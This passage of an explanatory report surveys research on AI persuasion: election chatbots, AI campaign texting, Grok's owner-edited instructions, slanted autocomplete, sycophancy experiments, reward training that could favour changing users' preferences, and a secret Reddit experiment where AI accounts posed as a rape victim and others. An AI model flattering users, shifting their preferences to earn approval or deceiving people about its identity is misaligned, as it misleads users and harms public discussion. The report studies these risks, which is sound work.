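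Comparing the randomly assigned groups at the follow-up avoids this. By then, the gap in candidate preference was 26% of its original size and not statistically distinguishable from zero. People who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were still 3 percentage points more likely to intend to vote for her, but intentions to vote for Trump no longer differed at all. Lin and colleagues point out that a direct comparison often misses small real effects. It is therefore plausible that a quarter to a third of the original effect lasted, but the American data can't rule out that much less remained.

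### Accuracy on the two sides

In all three countries, chatbots arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims. In the American experiment, an AI fact-checker with web access scored every message's accuracy from 0 to 100. The estimated score was about 88 for the pro-Harris chatbot's first message and 53 for the pro-Trump chatbot's. By the fourth message, the gap had narrowed to about 9 points, mostly because the pro-Trump chatbot became more accurate.

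The fact-checker's scores for news articles agreed well with those of professionals, and twelve other language models showed a similar gap between pro-Harris and pro-Trump messages. But the scores measured one-sidedness as well as error. One pro-Harris passage about her transparency scored 0, partly because the checker classed it as too subjective to assess. A pro-Trump passage scored 25 for crediting him with economic growth that had begun under Barack Obama. A politically balanced panel of about 800 Americans tended to agree with the checker, though they saw its verdicts before giving their own.

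Rand thinks the models copied a pattern in their training data, since several studies have found right-leaning material on the internet to be less accurate. If so, two campaigns could give the same model the same honest instructions, and one side's voters would still get less accurate information.

### Ordinary campaigning

Political scientists have long found that campaigns change few minds in general elections. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. Many voters are loyal to a party, most have heard about the candidates for months, and each side's advertising partly cancels out the other's.

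According to Waldron, the 3.9-point shift among likely Trump voters was roughly four times the effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The conversations took much longer than the video advertisements, as in the comparison by Chen and colleagues. Rand told Scientific American that the American shift was "not a huge effect". Its practical value to a campaign depends on how many voters will have the conversation.

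### Text messages in 2026

During the 2026 midterm campaign, several firms sold candidates AI systems that talk to voters by text message. The campaign loads the system with approved material on the candidate's policies. A person almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies, according to KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026). The AI answers questions, records what the voter cares about and sometimes tries to change their mind.

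One of these firms, Vector Political, told KERA News in July that it had sent 2.5 million texts that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported totals of more than 3 million texts and 35,000 conversations by late October, or about one conversation for every 86 texts. Vector also said that 5 to 10% of people respond. If each text had gone to a different person, far more than 35,000 people would have responded, so presumably many people received several texts, or a single reply did not count as a conversation.

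Very different candidates bought AI texting tools. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used one though he told CBS News he was "personally pretty against AI". Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, paid $170,000 to Daisychain, a company with a similar product, according to the Hindustan Times. It is hard to say how common this was, because many campaigns did not want to admit to it.

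Whether voters were told they were texting with an AI depended on their state and the firm texting them. California and North Dakota required campaigns to disclose this in the first message, but most states did not. Convos, another texting firm, encouraged its clients to disclose it anyway. In Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, its co-founder said that some people have longer conversations when they know they are talking to an AI. This was only an impression, but it fits the experiments, in which chatbots persuaded people who knew they were talking to an AI.

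A label therefore probably does little to reduce the effect. It also doesn't tell voters who controls the AI. Not knowing this bothered one Ohio voter, who told KERA News that even if an AI claimed to be giving her good information, she would have no idea who was behind it.

### What 35,000 conversations might achieve

If one person in 25 changes their voting intention, 35,000 conversations produce 1,400 changes. If a third of those last until election day, about 470 remain. This estimate depends on several assumptions:

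- Each conversation was with a different eligible voter who did not yet support the candidate.
- The AI tried to persuade all of them, for about as long as in the experiment.
- People who reply to a campaign text are as easy to persuade as paid participants.
- A third of the changes in intention survive until the vote.
- People vote as they say they will.
- The other side wins nobody back, and the texts put nobody off.

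The first two are almost certainly too generous, because supporters also reply to campaigns and some systems mainly collect opinions. The third could be wrong in either direction, because people who answer a political text may be unusually open to discussion or may already be firm partisans. Using different figures from the experiments changes the result a good deal.

| Figures used | Share who change | Share of changes that last | Lasting changes |
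|---|---|---|---|
| Rand's figures for the United States | 1 in 25 | one third | about 470 |
| Average change across all American participants | 1.4% to 2.1% | 26% | about 130 to 190 |
| Canada and Poland, with American persistence | 1 in 10 | one third | about 1,170 |

Vector's clients ran in different races, so even the highest figure, 470 votes, would rarely decide one. If those votes were spread evenly over 20 races, each candidate would gain about 24. A voter who switches candidates changes the margin by two votes, so the margin in each race would change by about 48.

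To move the margin by one percentage point in a Senate race with 4 million voters, a campaign would have to get 20,000 people to switch sides. On Rand's figures that would require 1.5 million conversations, which at Vector's rate would take about 130 million texts. The main obstacle is how few people want to talk, not how persuasive the conversations are. If they were twice as persuasive, the campaign would still need 750,000 of them in one state.

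The campaigns may benefit more from what voters tell the AI than from what the AI says to voters. If someone mentions the price of childcare, the campaign can address it in its next message. This information is equally useful to candidates who want to represent people and those who only want to know which promises to make to which voters.

### AI-made advertisements

Spending on advertisements made or altered with AI grew quickly. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) identified at least $19.7 million by late May, about 1% of advertising spending in congressional and gubernatorial races. After the election, the project estimated at least $187 million, more than 90% of it supporting Republicans, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. One advertisement showed El-Sayed and other left-wing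 politicians hiding inside a Trojan horse.

Strategists from both parties told NHPR that the advertisements had not been memorable or decisive. Many of the candidates they supported lost, but nobody knows how those candidates would have done with ordinary advertisements. The researchers found the advertisements partly through news coverage and AI disclaimers, so their list probably leaves out the ones that viewers mistook for real footage. If fake videos of opponents did persuade viewers, they would do it differently from Dai's argument generator, by giving viewers a false belief about what the opponent did. Viewers can correct that belief once they learn that the video is fake.

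### When voters ask the questions

Chatbots that people already use for other things don't have to persuade anyone to reply. About half of American adults used chatbots by June 2026, according to a Pew Research Center survey described in States United's *AI and Elections* (2026). Estimates of the share who have used AI for election information range from 8% (about 20 million people), in another Pew survey, to 40%, depending on how the question is asked.

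In October, researchers working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put voters' questions to seven AI products. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* reports that 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were inaccurate or out of date, and that 5.9% could have caused someone to miss a deadline or skip a required step. Such mistakes can prevent people from voting without changing their opinions.

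Political slant is harder to measure, partly because a chatbot may answer two people differently. Princeton CITP, a research centre at Princeton University, therefore tested ChatGPT through the accounts of 160 users in five states with close Senate races during the last four days before the vote. Through each account, the centre asked the same questions twice with memory on, which let ChatGPT draw on the user's earlier conversations, and twice with memory off. Two AI models then rated the slant of every answer on a seven-point scale, without being told whether memory had been on.

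With memory on, answers leaned towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, or somewhat less than a tenth of a point. Compared with the answer without memory, 19% of answers were at least a point closer to the user's party and 14% were at least a point further away. The tone and the political leaning of the sources hardly differed, so the slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised. For example, 56% of answers to Democrats named the Republican candidate first without memory, compared with 48% with memory on.

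An effect this small would be hard for any user to notice, and it pushed people towards views they already held. It may not matter much to the individual voter. It is more likely to harm discussion, because a Democrat and a Republican who ask the same question before an argument will start with slightly different accounts of the facts. The results are preliminary, and the shift for Republicans alone was too small to distinguish from chance.

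Before the election, when users named their main concern and asked ChatGPT whom to support, it recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers. About a week after the election, Princeton CITP repeated the test with 167 users, who now asked whom they should have voted for. ChatGPT named a candidate as the better match in 34 of 616 answers, most often a Democrat. The increase was the same whether ChatGPT's memory was on or off. The share of its answers to these questions that cited Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles official voting information, fell from 78% before the election to zero afterwards.

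It is unclear whether ChatGPT was responding to the end of the election or to the past tense. But its caution about recommending candidates did not outlast the election, which suggests that OpenAI had set special rules for that period.

The caution was also easy to get around. NPR posed as three voters in New York and asked five chatbots for recommendations. All five refused at first. When the supposed voter claimed to be in a hurry and asked for a quick list of suitable candidates, Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Meta AI supplied one, but Gemini did not. The lists matched preferences the voter had already stated, so they are closer to a voting guide than to an attempt at persuasion.

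### Grok and the owner's settings

Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, has changed several times in ways that reflected its owner's politics. On 14 May 2025 it began replying to unrelated questions by bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject Musk often posted about. xAI, the company that ran it, blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. In early July, after Musk complained that Grok repeated what the established media said, xAI told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI removed the instruction.

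The New York Times compared Grok's answers to a set of political questions before and after that summer's changes. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, while about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left. An owner can therefore shift a chatbot's politics within weeks by editing a few lines of text, but not very precisely. Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, reports tests from the 2024 campaign showing that other chatbots can be steered too. These tests measured the chatbots' answers, not their effect on people's opinions.

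Owners of AI assistants have advantages over campaigns. Users start the conversation, often with the kind of everyday assistant that Barnes expected to gain influence. A campaign's text message has an obvious purpose, but an assistant's default settings can influence users less visibly, through which issue an answer mentions first or which sources it cites. These settings can also affect every user on the same day.

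A rough calculation shows how much reach matters. Suppose that all 20 million people who asked AI about the election used one chatbot, and that its owner's settings were a twentieth as persuasive as the chatbots in the American experiment. One person in 500, or 40,000 people, would change their voting intention, and about 13,000 of those changes would last. That is nearly 30 times the estimate for Vector's conversations. But people use several competing chatbots, whose slants might partly cancel out, and nobody has measured whether subtle default settings have even a twentieth of the effect.

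Campaigns can't change these settings, but they can try to influence what chatbots find online. Some now design their websites for AI systems to read. The Hindustan Times describes dozens of fake local news sites, apparently written by AI, that were meant to get chatbots to describe certain candidates for Congress favorably. The chatbot's owner decides which of these sources it uses.

Owners do risk being caught. Users noticed Grok's changes almost immediately because it brought up South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. A slant the size of the one at Princeton would be much harder to spot. The researchers needed access to 160 volunteers' accounts and four copies of every answer to detect it.

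## Writing assistants and agreeable advisers

AI can also influence people who never ask it about politics. Email programs and word processors suggest ways to finish a sentence, which the writer can accept by pressing a key. Other people describe a quarrel to a chatbot and ask whether they were in the wrong. In both cases people see the AI as helping them, so they have little reason to guard against its influence.

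### Autocomplete with an opinion

Early experiments showed that a biased writing assistant could tilt people's reviews of restaurants and films. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such an assistant could also change what people think about a public issue. In the study, 1,506 Americans replied to a post in an imitation online forum about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others had an assistant running on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. It suggested a continuation whenever they stopped typing for three quarters of a second, and they could accept the suggestion word by word. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society in one group and bad for society in the other.

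People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and took only 11.5% whole from the assistant, which suggests that they weren't simply accepting whatever would finish the paid task. The effect was larger among those who wrote quickly, but even those who spent four to six minutes on the post leaned clearly towards the assistant's side.

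Their opinions shifted too, though less than their writing. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people with the favourable assistant called social media good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers (*d* = 0.22). The critical assistant's effect was about as large (*d* = 0.19). These effects are small, but they came from a few minutes with a tool whose suggestions were not presented as persuasion. Only 10% of people who already agreed with the assistant noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed.

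The unaided writers never saw the assistant's arguments, so the shift might have come from the information alone, which they could have got from a newspaper article. Sterling Williams-Ceci and much of the same team tested this in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone, some wrote with an assistant that favoured testing, and some read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing alone.

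On a five-point scale, those who used the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than those who wrote alone. The list had a weaker effect, so information does not seem to explain the whole shift. However, the list came before the writing and the suggestions came during it, so the timing may matter as much as the interaction.

About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, and their attitudes were still closer to its position. People decided for themselves whether to accept suggestions, so this group may differ from the rest in other ways. But in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, those who accepted none probably started out further from the assistant's position than average, so prior agreement is less likely to explain why they ended up closer to it.

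The other experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, votes for convicted felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant leaned left on some topics and right on others. People who used it moved towards its position, while unaided writers did not. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they began and told others straight afterwards. Neither made a difference; "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman of Cornell University, a senior member of the team, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

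The warnings may have failed because they did not tell writers which considerations the suggestions left out, and people still had to finish their sentences. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, Naaman takes the precaution of writing down his thoughts before turning to AI for help. The experiments did not test this, but it would at least give writers something to compare the suggestions with.

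These experiments measured attitudes to particular issues, not general value priorities, and only for a short time. The researchers made the assistants much more one-sided than an ordinary commercial product is likely to be. Naaman told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election. Autocomplete could do that only if it slanted the same way for most users and its effect lasted until they voted.

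### How a sentence can change its writer

Suppose someone writing about schools types "Standardised tests are", and the assistant suggests "the fairest way to compare students from different schools". The writer has no strong view, finds the sentence reasonable and accepts it.

According to self-perception theory, people partly work out what they think by observing what they do. The writer sees the sentence in their own essay and concludes that they must favour tests. Cognitive dissonance is a similar explanation for people who already had a view. They dislike the mismatch between what they believe and what they have just written, and reduce it by adjusting the belief.

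A third possibility is what psychologists call biased scanning. While considering the suggestion, the writer thinks about fairness instead of the classmate who froze in every exam, so fairness is the first thing that comes to mind when a survey asks for their opinion a few minutes later.

Biased scanning best explains why people who accepted no suggestions still shifted their views, since they had not written the assistant's words. It also fits *Reactive Writers* (2026), which describes how people who write with AI evaluate and develop the ideas on the screen instead of searching their memory for ideas. But suggestions can steer an essay even when the writer rejects their wording, so the other explanations remain possible. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not distinguish between the explanations.

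It looks less likely that good arguments gradually changed writers' minds. Jakesch and colleagues found that the assistant affected posts from the first sentence onwards, and that this effect did not grow as people read more suggestions. Biased scanning resembles the recruiter's selective facts, because the writer uses judgement, but mostly on considerations that someone else picked. Paragraph-length suggestions also seem to influence the opinions people express more than shorter ones do, according to the review of earlier work in *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024).

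### Flattery and personal quarrels

A writing assistant with a slant pushes its users towards a particular position, while a sycophantic chatbot supports whatever position the user already holds. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user rather than give accurate answers or good advice.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring how common sycophancy is in 11 language models from 2025 or earlier. They report that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, though this figure appears to be an average of gaps in percentage points. On ordinary requests for advice, human advisers endorsed what the person had done 39% of the time and the models about 87%, counting only replies that took a clear side, which most of the models' replies did not.

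The models also excused the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and other users had judged that they had. This is weaker evidence of flattery than it seems, because the researchers asked only for a verdict, and random answers would have excused about half of the writers.

The researchers then ran three experiments on how flattery affects people. In two of them, participants imagined being the writer of one of four forum posts and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, 800 Americans discussed a real quarrel from their own past with a chatbot for eight rounds. According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), participants had to remember a quarrel very similar to an example about relationship boundaries, interfering in someone else's business, leaving someone out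 or making someone uncomfortable. More than half of the people recruited did not qualify. The researchers chose ambiguous, fairly mild conflicts so that people's views could change and the conversations would not cause much distress.

Both chatbots in the live experiment ran on GPT-4o. One was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been, from 1 to 7. They also rated whether they should apologise, do something to improve the situation, or change something about themselves to stop it happening again. The average of these three ratings measured their willingness to repair the quarrel.

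| Experiment | Participants | Difference in feeling right | Difference in willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply supposedly from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The differences compare people who received approval with people who received criticism, so they do not show how far flattery moved anyone from where they would have been without a chatbot. In the live experiment, the flattering chatbot might have raised certainty by half a point and the critical one lowered it by the same amount, or the critical one might have caused nearly all of the difference. The experiment had no neutral chatbot to distinguish these possibilities. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took neutral replies as approval, which suggests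 that a chatbot may have to explicitly raise the other side of a quarrel to avoid encouraging its user.

This is the best available experimental evidence on how AI advice affects relations between people, but it covers only participants' intentions. No one checked whether they apologised, and the other people in the quarrels did not take part. The closest measure of behaviour came from participants in the imagined quarrels, who wrote a message to the other person, which is much easier than apologising to a real person. After criticism, 75% of these messages contained an apology or admission of fault, compared with 50% after approval.

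It is also unclear whether more willingness to apologise was always better. The forum's users had judged the writers in the imagined quarrels to be in the wrong, but nobody judged the real quarrels, and some participants may have been right to stand firm. The evidence that flattery made people's judgement less accurate is therefore stronger for the imagined quarrels, although the live experiment is more realistic.

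Participants nevertheless preferred the flattering chatbot. In the live experiment they rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. The other chatbot called their behaviour unacceptable, so this does not show that they would prefer flattery to tactful advice that recognised both sides.

One reason for the preference is that approval helps people keep seeing themselves as decent. Another is that participants did not recognise the flattery. They called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one. In the experiment that varied the supposed author, people who considered the adviser more objective were also more strongly affected by its approval. Believing that an AI had written the reply lowered their trust in it but not its influence on their judgement. Similarly, the participants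 studied by Landes and colleagues followed advisers they had rated poorly.

The flattering replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. Suppose two sisters have argued about who should look after their father, and each describes the argument to her own chatbot. Each hears that her feelings make sense and that she has already done a lot. If the experimental results carry over to this case, both will be surer of themselves the next time they speak, and neither will want to apologise first. This would damage the discussion between them, even though neither sister has heard a clever argument for a false conclusion or changed her values.

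### Moral verdicts in real conversations

Experiments cannot show how often people ask for this kind of judgement in ordinary life. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, language models read and graded the conversations.

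They call a value judgement distorted if it is not true to the person's own values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. The person knows that the forest matters ecologically but, under unnoticed pressure from a chatbot, comes to think that economic needs should come first. The person's factual beliefs are still correct, but the weight they give those facts has changed.

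A transcript rarely reveals a person's real values, so the researchers measured the potential for distortion, meaning how far the user handed moral judgements over to Claude. Handing over a judgement does no harm if the verdict fits the user's values, but it allows Claude's values to replace the user's.

| Severity | What the user does | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Sometimes asks for Claude's opinion on values, but keeps the final say | 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 |
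| Moderate | Regularly asks Claude to say what is right, or whether they are a good person | about 1 in 210 (estimate) |
| Severe | Systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |

The mild and severe figures come from Anthropic's summary of the study, and the mild range also covers distorted beliefs and actions. The moderate figure is a rough estimate. It assumes that the sample contained no conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgements beyond the 7,883 that the researchers analysed. At the severe rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 severe cases daily.

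Many of these conversations resembled the quarrels that Cheng and colleagues studied. Users asked "am I wrong" or "what should I do", and Claude called their partners toxic or narcissistic and told them to leave. Users almost always asked for these verdicts and rarely disagreed with them. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of distortion, the highest rate of any topic.

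The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user expressing regret. They found no such signs for distorted value judgements in the main sample, but did find them for distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations. Some users regretted sending a partner or relative a message drafted by Claude, saying things like "it wasn't me". This is direct evidence of trouble in offline relationships, though only from the user's side.

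The lack of confirmed value distortion is weak evidence that it did not happen, because a case is confirmed only if the user notices the change, regrets it and says so in the same conversation. Someone whose values had really shifted might not regret it.

Users tended to like conversations in which they gave up some of their judgement. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated interactions, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. This was true for beliefs, value judgements and actions. The few with signs of actual value distortion scored well below average, probably because regret was one of those signs. People who choose to rate conversations are not typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious answer to the same question.

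Machine grading adds a good deal of uncertainty. More than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's grade, but there are only four levels, from none to severe. A grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level on every conversation that was not severe. Rare cases are also easy to overcount. If the model wrongly marked one ordinary conversation in 4,200 as severe, half of the conversations it marked severe would be mistakes. An initial filter also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating their figures as precise. Comparisons between topics are probably more reliable than the rates themselves, unless the grader makes more mistakes on some topics than on others.

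### Training on approval

Companies often use people's ratings in post-training, the further training that makes a language model behave in a chosen way. If users prefer flattery, this training can make a model more flattering even if no one at the company wants that. Dai worried about this kind of accident. More strangely, the training might reward a system for changing what its users want.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a news briefing every day for ten days and rates each one from 0 to 1. They like careful briefings that give both sides of a story. These are hard to write well, so they average 0.6. The chatbot could instead fill the first two briefings with angry stories about a group the reader mildly dislikes. The reader rates these at only 0.3 but develops a taste for them. Angry stories are easy to write, so the remaining eight briefings get 0.9 each.

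| | First two turns | Next eight turns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the existing taste | 0.6 each | 0.6 each | 6.0 |
| Change the taste, then serve the new one | 0.3 each | 0.9 each | 7.8 |

Training that adds up ratings over all ten turns would favour changing the reader's taste. This could happen without the chatbot planning it or its makers knowing, because training tries many variations in behaviour and strengthens those that score well, whatever the reason.

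Micah Carroll and colleagues analyse this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). A reward function is the rule that scores a system's behaviour in training. If the rule treats people's preferences as fixed, the system gets full credit for satisfying a preference that it created.

The example assumes that two briefings can change a person's taste, that the new taste lasts and that it is easier to satisfy. It also assumes that training takes enough later turns into account. Both strategies score a total of 2.4 over four turns, so changing the taste gives a higher total only in longer exchanges. If each reply were scored separately, training would favor a reply that scores 0.6 over one that scores 0.3.

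The example also treats a point of approval from the changed reader as equal to one from the original reader. If the original reader would have rated the later angry briefings at 0.2, the second strategy is worth only 2.2 by that reader's standards, compared with 6.0 for the first. Judging both strategies by the original reader's tastes would prevent this kind of gaming, but the same rule would penalise a chatbot that introduced someone to difficult music they came to love. This is again the problem of deciding which value changes are legitimate, and approval ratings don't contain the information needed to solve it.

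Flattery is easier for a system to learn because the system doesn't have to accept lower reward at first. In the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people rated the flattering system more highly after only one conversation, so even training based only on the current reply could reward flattery. Deployed systems have at times become too flattering, and in 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update after a public backlash over its sycophancy.

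That is evidence of a system adapting to its users, but neither it nor the studies of flattery and of Claude show a system changing what users want in order to earn better ratings. Sharma and colleagues found that the potential for distortion rose in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. This may be because the mix of people giving feedback changed, or because users became more willing to confide in Claude.

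The researchers also directly tested one part of the training process, a preference model, which is trained to predict which replies people will like, much like the reward model in the British persuasion study. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over the user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model choose among them. The replies it chose took over the user's judgement about as often as replies picked without it, so the model neither made the problem noticeably worse nor corrected it. The test covered only single replies to artificial prompts, so it could not detect a strategy that works only after several turns.

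### Do chatbots make people more alike?

When millions of people write with the same few models, their writing may become more similar even if nobody is trying to influence them. There is fairly good evidence that this happens while people are using the tools. Rahman and colleagues review a study in which stories written with AI ideas resembled each other more than stories written without them. *When Stereotypes GTG* summarises an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which the similarity of argumentative essays depended on how varied the model's suggestions were, so how uniform the writing becomes is partly a design choice.

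The change can also favour one culture. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) presents it as harmful to non-Western writers, who may lose details that matter to them. Writers can resist by telling the model what style they want, but they first have to notice the problem.

People who write similar essays may still think differently. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines a different risk, that AI help changes how readers perceive a writer and the writer's views. If an assistant makes an unsure writer's letter sound firm, the reader may wrongly think the writer is certain. Two people could then disagree over positions that neither holds.

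There is much less evidence about speech. Sharma and colleagues cite an analysis of the British parliamentary record that found sudden increases in certain expressions and concluded that members of Parliament were using ChatGPT to write speeches. But a prepared speech is written text read aloud, so this does not show that people talk differently when no AI has helped them.

In the most direct test of whether chatbots make people's moral reasoning more alike, Rahman and colleagues found that non-directive chatbots briefly moved people's value priorities in the same direction but did not make those priorities detectably more alike. Both results can hold because if everyone in a group gives achievement 0.4 points more importance, the average rises but people remain as far apart as before. Participants' written advice did not become detectably more alike either, although it kept words and ideas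 from their own conversations. Each chatbot talked with 50 people for at most ten minutes, so the experiment could have missed a small effect and could not detect one that takes months.

Sycophancy may even make people's opinions less likely to converge. A chatbot that agrees with everyone repeats each user's own view. ChatGPT's election answers did this very slightly when it could draw on earlier conversations. With such a chatbot, the two sisters might write to each other in much the same polished style while each became more certain that the other was wrong.

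## The Reddit experiment and the arrival of AI commenters

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum to find out how persuasive AI is outside the laboratory. Unlike people who use a writing assistant or ask a chatbot about a quarrel, the forum members who argued with these accounts did not know that they were dealing with AI and took them for other users. The results suggest that AI can be very persuasive, but the experiment also left members unsure who they had been talking to.

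### Deltas and invented lives

The forum, r/ChangeMyView, has almost four million users. People post opinions for others to argue against, and every direct reply must challenge at least part of the opinion. If a comment leads the poster to reconsider, even without switching sides, the poster awards it a "delta", the mathematical symbol for change. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' anonymous draft, gives the example of a poster who wanted higher pay for teachers of hard-to-staff subjects and awarded a delta to a commenter for raising factors the poster had ignored.

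The researchers' software skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and assigned the rest at random to three conditions. In the generic condition, language models received only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. In the third condition, a version of GPT-4o with extra training on comments that had earned deltas wrote in the forum's style.

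In every condition, the software produced sixteen replies and an AI judge picked one in a knockout tournament, much like the choice among twenty replies in the British study. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content before it went online.

Published counts of the comments differ. The draft covers 1,061 posts. 404 Media's first report, which Administrata reposted as *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, gives 1,783 comments from 34 accounts. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports 1,532 comments from 33 accounts in the archive that the moderators later released.

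Many comments included an invented life story. *META*, the moderators' announcement (CMV Mod Team, 2025), lists comments in the voice of a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. Jaidka and Ahmed had a language model classify the whole archive. It labelled 43% of comments as making a first-person claim to some identity and 65% as appealing to personal experience. It also labelled 46% as referring to the other person's identity, but this category is broad enough that one reply counted because it mentioned teenagers.

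| Who wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, forum's own style | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human commenters | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

If the three AI conditions were about equal in size, personalised comments earned only about two more deltas than generic ones. Personalisation seems to have added little to persuasion, as in the British study.

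### Disclosure and withdrawal

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators asked them to apologise and not to publish, and complained to the university. A faculty ethics commission replied that it had formally warned the lead researcher, but also that the project "yields important insights", that the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. On 26 April the moderators told the forum's members about it.

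Two days later Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts and prepared legal demands. The university then responded in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. It said its ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers broke the forum's rules and did not tell participants about the experiment. The committee promised stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before future experiments.

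The researchers apologised, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025) reports that one of them told a colleague the team was receiving dozens of death threats.

### How good is the evidence?

A delta is an imperfect measure of persuasion. Posters can award one for a small concession as well as for a complete change of mind, and some may do so out of politeness because the exchange is public. Nobody asked the posters weeks later whether they still held the new view. Deltas also don't measure the effect on silent readers, who probably outnumber the posters.

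They are also poor evidence about values. The comments covered topics such as pit bulls, the housing crisis and diversity programmes, and a new fact can change a poster's mind about any of these. According to the moderators, the ethics commission had authorised "values based arguments", and the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again.

The comparison between AI and human commenters is less reliable than the comparison between the AI conditions, because human replies were not randomly assigned to posts. The human figure also includes people who wrote a single hurried sentence. To address this, the draft ranks the AI against individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in a year. The personalised comments would have ranked in the 99th percentile, and in the 98th among users with many earlier deltas. This is impressive, though more than four in five comments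 at that level still failed to earn a delta. The AI accounts also had an unfair advantage over honest people, because they could invent a suitable past for each discussion.

The researchers also excluded posts that were later deleted, which left 478 of the 1,061 posts. Posters who found the replies unconvincing may have been more likely to delete their posts. If none of the comments on the deleted posts had earned a delta, the AI's overall success rate would fall from about 15% to under 7%. The draft does not report whether the human figure also excludes deleted posts.

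The researchers later claimed 137 deltas for all 1,783 comments, a rate of 7.7%. That is still nearly three times the human figure, and it may understate how persuasive the comments were, because Reddit's spam filters had shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts. Shadowbanning hides an account's comments from other users, so some comments may have had no readers.

Despite these problems, the experiment adds to the laboratory studies because the posters were unpaid, chose their own topics and had no reason to please a researcher. The AI's comments also had to compete with replies from people. Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that few people outside an experiment would give an AI their attention, but people on the forum did. Members of r/ChangeMyView are unusually attentive, though, because they come to the forum to hear objections to their views.

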